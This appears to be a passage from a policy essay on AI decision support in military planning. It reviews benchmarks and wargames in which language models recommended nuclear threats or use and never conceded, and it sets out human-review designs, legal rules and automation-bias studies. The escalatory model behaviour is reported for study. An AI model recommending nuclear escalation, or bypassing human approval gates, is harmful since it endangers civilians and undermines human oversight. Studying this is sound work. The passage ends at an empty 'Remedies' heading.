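The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, for the kind of recommendations a staff might make. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied which country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, though the results do little to promote such software.

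Half of the scenarios concerned conflict escalation and offered five choices, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The models almost never recommended nuclear use, but they recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The rate also varied by country, averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

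The inconsistency is more troubling for anyone who relies on such advice. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the conflict escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asks only once cannot tell that the next answer might have been the opposite.

Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, a Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change.

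The study's arms control question also left out the answer the models gave most often once they could. It originally let them recommend only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra choice, 14 of 24 answers chose it, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

Other experiments have the models play national leaders, so they are weaker evidence about advice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models could make eight kinds of concession, up to complete surrender, but none made any in 329 turns. GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game without a deadline, but it was far more aggressive in games with one and won three-quarters of them. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole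 change. Even so, staffs usually want advice by a certain time, and stating a deadline in the prompt may affect the advice they get.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm about escalation is premature. They ran a fourteen-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries, and they scored each action by how much it worsened the conflict. Adding an instruction of fewer than fifty words that told the model to consider ways to calm the situation cut the average score by 57 per cent. Lowering the model's randomness setting cut it by 48 per cent.

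These remedies are useful and easy to apply, if they work on larger models. That a few words can change the advice so much is also further evidence that it isn't neutral. A commander who reads the recommendation may never see the instruction that shaped it, and someone could just as easily write an instruction that favours attack.

Comparisons with people have not settled whether language models favour force. The 2024 study *Human vs. Machine* compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis, and Jensen and colleagues cite work on such a crisis in which models could be more aggressive than the experts. In a Taiwan Strait game in December 2023, however, the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive than the human team's, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). League and Dawson (2026) answer "We Don't Know" in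 the full title of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, written after a wargame between two AI-run nuclear powers.

### Human staffs frame choices too

Human staffs also influence their commanders. An officer who favours one option can present it between a reckless one and a weak one, and experienced commanders know this tactic. Influence alone is therefore no reason to reject AI advice.

A commander may find a model's influence harder to detect and correct than a staff officer's. Commanders learn their officers' leanings and can ask why the third option looks so weak. A model can also generate an explanation, but it may have little to do with what produced the ranking. Officers' habits vary between headquarters, while the same model used in twenty headquarters could tilt all twenty plans the same way. Denzel points out that slow drafting forced planners to dwell on hard issues, so a finished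 plan used to show at least that someone had spent time on the problem.

People outside the chain of command can also change what a model recommends. Wei and Shu note in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) that a person can be nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the options, for example by updating the model or restricting its use.

It is less clear that models are more erratic than people, because Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on the same scenarios. Experts might also give different answers if asked the same question five times.

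The objection shows that advisory outputs can be unsafe, but they still differ from tasking outputs. A commander who suspects that advice is slanted can ask for another option before the trucks leave. By the time the commander suspects a problem with a tasking output, the trucks may already be on the road.

### Two designs for keeping outputs advisory

Wei and Shu propose a rule they call non-self-execution, under which model output "cannot directly trigger kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential action". In their design, models return structured text instead of executable commands. State-controlled software checks the text against its own limits, people review it at set points, and only authorised officials can turn it into an operational decision. COA-GPT would arguably comply, since a person approved each plan before the program converted it into unit commands, but the rule does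 not ensure that the person deciding does so carefully.

The rule's wording could also let smaller actions go ahead without approval, since redirecting a drone or ordering ammunition is not obviously kinetic, coercive or strategically consequential. Elsewhere, Wei and Shu require approval for any "operationally consequential" action, which is broader and probably covers both. A headquarters that adopted the rule would do better to apply it to every tasking output and list the exceptions as standing authorisations.

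Braga and colleagues' design for Brazil's navy, army and air force requires a person to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. A coordinating agent divides a request among specialised agents, each with limited data and tools. Administrative agents have the most freedom to search and combine data, but they may produce only reports and analyses. Tactical agents may issue immediate alerts and suggestions, but any action that affects weapons stays under direct human control.

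The gate works only if the recommendations that could affect operations reach it. Someone has to identify those recommendations, and if the coordinating agent does it, software determines what people get to approve. The gate must also stay closed when nobody responds, because releasing a recommendation automatically after, say, ten minutes would mean accepting it by default.

Both designs are proposals, and neither paper reports a test. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental. Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, but they propose to try one in a simulated joint exercise and measure, among other things, how often people override the agents and how long approval takes. A low override rate would be hard to interpret, because officers may approve nearly everything either because the advice is excellent or because they have stopped reading it.

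## When human review is required

A headquarters may have to review an AI output because the law or its government's policy requires it, or because a mistake would do too much harm. The law of war requires care in every attack, whatever tool proposed the target, but it doesn't regulate fuel orders. American policy on autonomy covers weapons but not most planning software. The likely consequences of an error can justify a review even when neither law nor policy requires one, for instance before an AI agent reroutes every convoy in a division.

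Human review means that a person examines an output and can reject or change it before it takes effect, so monitoring does not count.

### The legal duty to verify a target

The main legal duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that protects civilians in international wars. Under paragraph 2(a), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects, and are not specially protected. The paragraph also requires them to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and not to launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 57 also requires cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

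The duty to verify targets covers people who plan attacks as well as people who decide on them, so it can apply to a staff officer who puts a building on a strike list but has no release authority. If an AI agent proposes the building, the people who plan and approve the attack still have to verify it.

When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. A platoon under fire can verify very little, but a headquarters planning to strike a warehouse tomorrow can send a drone to look at it.

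The duty to review AI recommendations follows from the duty to verify targets under Article 57, although the article does not mention AI or human review. When a system identifies a building as a military objective, planners have to verify that it is one. AI can help them, and a well-tested system that detects signs of civilian life in drone video might even be one of the feasible precautions if the headquarters has it available. But the system that nominated a target cannot verify it by repeating its reasons, so somebody has to compare the nomination with other evidence.

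The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol accepts that planners depend on information from others and cannot know every target personally. But it says that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information and, if necessary, order reconnaissance. The seven-year-old warehouse entry in the invented example would create at least that much doubt. On decision support, the Red Cross holds that people must make the legal judgements in an attack, and that software should support those judgements, not replace them. Commanders need not ignore machine analysis, but an officer who merely confirms a recommendation would not meet this standard.

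More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, Australia and China, but not the United States or Israel. The Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, though the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats this as a standard of diligence, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible. Since July 2023 the manual has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. For the warehouse, the American and treaty standards would probably lead to the same drone flight.

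A newer treaty is at least two years away. In November 2026, the countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises press reports. These countries decide by consensus, and the instrument may not be binding. The talks concern weapons that can select and kill a target without a person making the final decision, so even a strong agreement might not cover software that only recommends targets.

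### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

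The Directive mainly requires officials to review the weapon itself, before anyone uses it. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do ships' automatic guns if an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed vessel against objects such as missiles.

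The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. Congress can then object, but the weapon may already be in the field.

The word "appropriate" gives commanders considerable discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of war and even between functions of the same weapon. The standard requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander could therefore comply by sending an approved autonomous weapon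 into a defined area for an hour, even if nobody examined the individual targets it selected there. The Directive's separate clause on when a weapon must stop or seek an operator's input limits this discretion somewhat.

The Directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the research group IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the exclusion of non-weapon systems. They argue that decision-support systems have been neglected because officials assume that software which only shapes a use of force leaves human judgement intact. In their view, such software narrows the options before the human sees them. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates or recommends targets, and to have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each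 stage of targeting. They also want readable records of the model's reasoning and legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare.

This account of the Directive's scope is correct, but the exclusion has an odd result. Suppose Maven recommends a building, an officer selects it, and a guided missile flies to its coordinates. Because an operator selected the target, the missile counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The Directive does not regulate the recommendation, even if the officer had no other reason to choose that building.

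Some rules do apply to decision support. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which apply beyond weapons, commit personnel to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the law of war governs the strike itself. But neither specifies which recommendations an officer should check before acting on them.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that it is unclear where agents that propose courses of action fall under the Directive. An agent that only proposes appears to be outside it. The harder case is an agent that proposes a target and, after approval, sends the coordinates to a launcher, because it is arguably part of the weapon system.

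The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also unclear in some cases. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The swarm may hunt them one by one if the operator selected those tanks wherever they go. But if the operator selected the formation only as long as it holds together, each tank the swarm finds is a new target that nobody has reviewed.

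### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public standard. An unpublished revision is possible, and Congress could know about it, because a law from the 2024 fiscal year requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

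Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" but does not specify who would carry it out. In a June letter to the Secretary of War, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new Directive would protect US personnel from autonomous weapons and said it would increase the danger to civilians. Without the Directive's text, nobody outside the government can check that prediction.

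The memorandum also orders a governance policy for AI in national security systems generally, which may matter more for planning software. The policy must be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules depend on how an agency uses an AI output, and would apply whether or not the software is a weapon.

According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security already requires human oversight when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, health, safety or critical infrastructure. The department also forbids officials to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests or searches. A similar rule at the Pentagon would cover target recommendations.

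The policy would need some changes first. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions. The policy also treats translation and transcription as support functions, so using AI for them does not count as relying solely on AI, but in targeting, a mistranslated phone call might be the main reason for a strike.

### British, Australian and NATO rules

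Britain's 2022 defence AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, whereas US policy does not prohibit them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

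In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a "system of control" that spreads human decisions over design, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting. This realistically describes how a force controls a weapon, and it also suits planning software, where many errors start long before an officer sees a recommendation. Its weakness is that people at each stage may assume someone at another stage has checked the output.

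NATO's 2021 principles cover all military AI, including planning assistants as well as missiles. They require clear human responsibility, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch a system off. They are broader than Directive 3000.09 but vaguer, so a staff officer could not use them to decide whether a particular draft needs a second reader.

The British and American wordings use different adjectives, but both let the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances, and both concentrate on weapons. In a coalition, the sharper difference is legal, because Article 57 binds British and Australian officers as treaty law even when an American system produces the target.

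### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to be more specific about what "appropriate" judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 would require systems to let operators supervise them, interrupt them and take manual control. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

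The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) connects the phrase with a provision from Senator Mark Kelly. A commander can be responsible for a strike they never examined, so the record-keeping rule may do more good. An investigator could use the records to see what the system relied on and, if they include the operator's actions, whether anyone opened the evidence.

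None of this was law in early December 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's version. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* shows that parts of the final act were still in doubt after 3 December. If Congress does not enact a bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress must start again.

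### Nuclear decisions

The strictest American wording on human involvement concerns nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end the use of these weapons.

"Executing" covers tasking outputs, such as a message that directs a crew to launch. "Informing" extends the rule to advisory outputs. For example, software may combine radar and satellite data into a warning of incoming missiles. The President may have only minutes to decide how to respond and little else to go on, even though the warning itself doesn't launch anything. Similar reasoning applies to recommendations, especially because the language models that Jensen and colleagues tested sometimes switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options when asked the same question again.

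The rule requires a person between the software and the President. That person will add very little unless they can check the warning against another source. The rule does not bar AI from early warning, and it leaves open which actions are "critical".

It is uncertain whether the full rule still stands. A framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 repeated it as a prohibition on removing the human. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which most naturally includes the framework. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. NSPM-11 does not name the 2022 review, but the review states an earlier administration's policy, which a new administration can drop without Congress's approval.

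The protection for execution has firmer support. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's new draft would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft would not. Under the draft, a President would have to make the launch decision personally but could choose from targets that software had selected.

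In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control and involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a useful statement from two rivals, but it did not cover the warnings and advice on which the decision would depend.

### Triggers based on consequences

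Most staff work involves neither a weapon nor an attack, so a headquarters has to decide for itself which AI outputs in that work need review. The Pentagon's software rules offer a model. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed an instruction on 31 August 2026 that took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". All such code must undergo review and security testing at least similar to that for human-written code. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the result.

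A staff could likewise enter an AI-generated grid reference into the plan as unverified, and keep that label however well written the surrounding paragraph is. Everything would get routine checks, and anything that could do serious damage would also need a named person's approval. The comparison is limited because developers can run code in a test environment and repair it before release, whereas wargaming a strike won't reveal whether a family has moved into the building.

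The table adapts the idea to military planning. Its triggers and reviewers are a proposal, and no government has adopted them as a set.

| Trigger | Example | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal effect | An agent adds a building to a strike list | The commander with authority to engage the target, after advice from an intelligence officer and a lawyer |
| Irreversibility | A plan calls for destroying the only bridge at a crossing | The commander responsible for the whole area that depends on the bridge |
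| Civilians at risk | A fuel convoy's new route passes a crowded hospital | A commander with authority to accept the risk, after legal advice |
| Novelty | A routing agent meets flooding that its testers never included | The senior staff officer for transport, with someone who knows the system's limits |
| Low confidence | Two reports disagree about who uses a warehouse | An analyst who can open both reports and request new information |
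| Number of people or units affected | A map entry would stop every convoy in the division | The operations officer, or a commander with authority over all the units |

When several triggers apply, every reviewer they require must review the output, and the most senior of them decides. However, a more senior reviewer is not always a better one. A general may know less about two conflicting intelligence reports than the analyst who handles them every day, so sending the conflict straight to the general would waste time and might settle it badly.

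A low confidence score should add a human review, but reviews required for other reasons should still happen when the score is high. The 0.94 confidence score in the Australian targeting example came from the same model as the recommendation, so both could have been wrong for the same reason. Any review threshold based on the number of units affected also has to apply to the total over a period. Otherwise an agent could move forty trucks in forty separate orders without triggering a review.

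In the invented example, resupply with the division's own trucks on a familiar road might meet none of these triggers. The option with borrowed trucks meets the trigger for the number of units affected, because it involves another division. The warehouse strike meets the triggers for lethal effect and low confidence, and probably the one for civilians. An analyst can start checking the warehouse at once, but the strike has to wait for a commander with authority to approve it.

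### If everything needs review

A serious objection to broad review is that people who must examine everything stop examining anything carefully. If AI had generated all of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the campaign against Iran, and each had passed through only three stages, the rule that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose would have required about 39,000 careful reviews, not counting targets that reviewers rejected. Officers with that workload might well approve everything and still leave a complete record of approvals.

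If an officer has to approve every routine output, such as fuel requests and map notes, the one dangerous entry will look like all the others. Automated checks and narrow standing authorisations are better for this work, and human review should be kept for outputs that meet a trigger.

The objection is much weaker for strikes, because the duty to verify applies to each attack. A headquarters cannot examine one target in ten and treat the other nine as verified. If its reviewers can properly examine 50 targets a day, it should plan for about 50 strikes, even if the software recommends 500.

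A commander could argue that "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and that less checking is feasible when there are 500 targets. This argument is fair if the enemy sets the pace, for example by firing rockets at a city from launchers that keep moving, but weak if the headquarters' own software produced the long list and the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow. The law doesn't specify a number of checks or minutes, and how far a force may use a workload it created as a reason to check less is open to dispute.

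Someone or something also has to notice when an output meets a trigger. Simple software can tell whether an output names a target, goes to another unit or sends a convoy past a hospital on the map. It is far less reliable at recognising new situations, because a system may treat a strange situation as a familiar one and report high confidence. Staff therefore need to carefully examine a random sample of unflagged outputs. If they find one that should have gone to a commander, they need to change the triggers and recheck the outputs already released.

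## What a review needs in order to catch errors

To catch errors in AI outputs, a reviewer needs enough time, access to the underlying evidence, competence, independence from how the AI frames the problem, and real power to refuse. Having plenty of one rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, an expert imagery analyst with 20 seconds may do no better than a novice with an hour.

### Time

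Four reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 2,400 minutes between them. If software sends them 300 recommendations that day, they can spend 8 minutes on each, or 48 seconds if it sends 3,000. Both figures overstate the time available because they don't allow for meals, handovers or waiting for images to load.

An analyst who has 8 minutes to review a building can open the latest image, check its date, read the report behind the recommendation and search the no-strike list, but with 48 seconds can only read the summary and glance at the image. A rushed analyst looks for entries that seem odd, so they will probably miss a wrong entry that looks ordinary, like the warehouse in the invented example.

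A team can spend more time on some recommendations than on others. If 270 of the 300 recommendations are routine and take 4 minutes each, the other 30 can have 44 minutes each. This works much less well with 3,000 recommendations and the same total time. Even if the reviewers spent only half a minute on each of 2,700 routine ones, they would have three and a half minutes for each of the other 300.

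Giving all 3,000 the full 8 minutes would take 40 reviewers, but armed forces often buy AI so that they can use fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. But some of the people in the larger cell presumably handled the evidence themselves and could notice when a photograph was old.

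On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot itself pass legislation, held a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, according to its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Their concern is supported wherever the number of recommendations grows faster than the number of reviewers, because reviewers then have less time for each one. It is harder to tell whether this has already happened in American headquarters, because the Pentagon does not appear to publish how long its officers spend on each target.

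### Evidence and competence

A reviewer has to be able to open the evidence behind a recommendation, such as the image, the intercepted call or the analyst's report, and see when it was collected. Without that access, the reviewer can only check whether the machine's summary makes sense, and a summary such as "Warehouse, military storage" can make sense even when it is wrong.

Errors can also enter the evidence before it reaches the reviewer. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter from three senior Democrats about a public report that US Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed intelligence containing possible AI fabrications. The report linked the false information to an interdiction mission that the military called off. The material the senators released does not independently establish any of this. If it did happen, an officer who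 checked a target against that intelligence would have found that the two agreed and might have taken this as confirmation. A reviewer therefore needs to trace a claim back to something a sensor or person recorded.

A competent reviewer needs to know both the subject of the plan, such as aircraft and weapons for an air plan, and the kinds of mistakes the software tends to make. An unqualified reviewer can look diligent by correcting unit names, times and spelling, yet pass a plan that relies on a sensor that can't see through cloud. Air Force planning software made a similar error in 2025, when it failed to choose the right sensor for the weather.

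### Independence and power to refuse

An independent reviewer forms a view of the facts before deciding whether the machine's answer fits them. A reviewer who isn't independent starts with the answer, looks for something wrong with it, and accepts it if nothing stands out. This kind of review is especially likely to miss omissions. An officer going through a list of 40 buildings can strike off the bad entries but won't notice a rocket launcher that the software failed to list.

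Power to refuse means that a refusal stops the action and does not damage the reviewer's career. Without it, a reviewer may be able to approve a target with one click but have to justify a refusal in writing and call an impatient superior. A refused target may also reappear in the next batch until another officer approves it. An inspector could test for this by checking what happened to each target in the last twenty refusals and, a few months later, to each reviewer.

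Senior commanders can remove this power without meaning to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the procedures, not from operator bias. Retraining the operator would do little to prevent them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 involving American Patriot air defence missiles, in which three people died. Failures in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed to both, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

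Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the features were partly or fully hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomized whether its advice was right.

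People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

However, the curve includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures reliance on AI more than bias. Participants also had good reason to want advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would have produced 2.5. Listening to an adviser isn't necessarily a sign of bias in people who can barely do the task themselves.

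A second experiment with the same design handled both problems better. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. They measured bias only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer.

The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the civilians in 9 per cent. But these percentages include many trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates rose to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets did clearly better, but they still followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve on a task they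 could check by eye.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI. They had also scored 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. The cadets were students and no lives depended on their answers, so experienced officers at the end of a night shift might do better or worse.

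The study also gives a doubtful figure for distrust, reporting that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. If that were right, distrust would be a much bigger problem than automation bias. But the 516 trials counted seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping a correct answer in those rounds is hardly a sign of distrust. The cadets did five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of their rounds, which comes to roughly 519 trials, close to the study's total.

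The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was labelled as well tested, against 4.6 per cent when it was labelled as still in training. The label had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good judgement, which it would be if such labels were accurate. A headquarters that calls its software "validated" should expect reviewers to question it less, even on a task that nobody validated it for.

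A more reliable machine can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 500 entries has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Reviewers therefore still need to be tested even when the software improves.

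### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies build AI planning tools and military personnel work with the tools or compete against them. The Air Force said that planning in the first trial, in 2025, was seven times faster with no increase in errors. The next two trials produced more detailed figures.

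| | DASH-2, summer 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Write courses of action for varied problems, such as an airstrike or a damaged air base |
| People | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48 per cent of options viable |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97 per cent of options viable for the best tool |

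The Air Force's accounts of how well the AI performed in DASH-2 differ slightly. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The human plans may have had just as many faults. Claude described the AI's errors as subtle, including the mismatch between sensor and weather, and said that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

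Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 8 minutes per solution, checking the solutions to a single problem would take the four reviewers their entire day. A person or software would have to shorten the list first, and if software does it, the reviewers will never see most of what it rejected.

The Air Force ran the programme and also judged which DASH-3 plans were viable. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* does not report whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. The headline result compares the best of several tools with the human participants in general, which favours AI. It would be fairer to compare the typical tool with the typical team, or the best tool with the best team.

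Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, one hour to solve them and about 20 pages of briefing material. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing data so its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

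Another weak point is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore little evidence of whether the tools had overcome the sort of error Claude described a few months earlier.

The trials are good evidence that AI can produce plans quickly, and fair evidence that it can produce decent ones. They are poor evidence about how well people review those plans, because the published results do not include how many of the AI's errors people caught. The Air Force could measure this by giving operators a set of AI plans with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find, first with plenty of time and then with very little.

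One lieutenant told Henley that she began as a sceptic but her trust grew after she saw outputs that were "about 80% solutions". Her trust seems reasonable if she went on to find the remaining 20 per cent. Later trials have continued to emphasise speed. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports quicker decisions and better teamwork between people and machines.

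### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegation of empty review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to help produce targets. Gospel mainly proposes buildings, while Lavender concerns people the military suspects of belonging to armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that newer technology had produced 100 in a day.

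In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to these accounts, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target that Lavender had proposed before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The six officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Checking the target's sex would catch very few of those errors, because a man wrongly linked to Hamas would pass.

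The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

Kahn and colleagues have since written that the reports of operators having only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect". They rely on a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024 and say that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence human commanders required before a strike. Their judgment deserves some weight, but it appears in a single footnote of a paper that sets the controversy aside. The public record supports the claim that Israel used Lavender in targeting, but it does not establish how long officers usually spent on a target. Only timed records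 of the approvals could settle that.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the allegation changes but doesn't disappear. If commanders accepted as a target anyone judged 80 per cent likely to be a militant, an officer could spend an hour on each file, apply the rule perfectly and still approve strikes on many people who were not militants. More time helps a reviewer find mistakes in applying a standard, but it can't correct a standard that is too low.

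### Remedies

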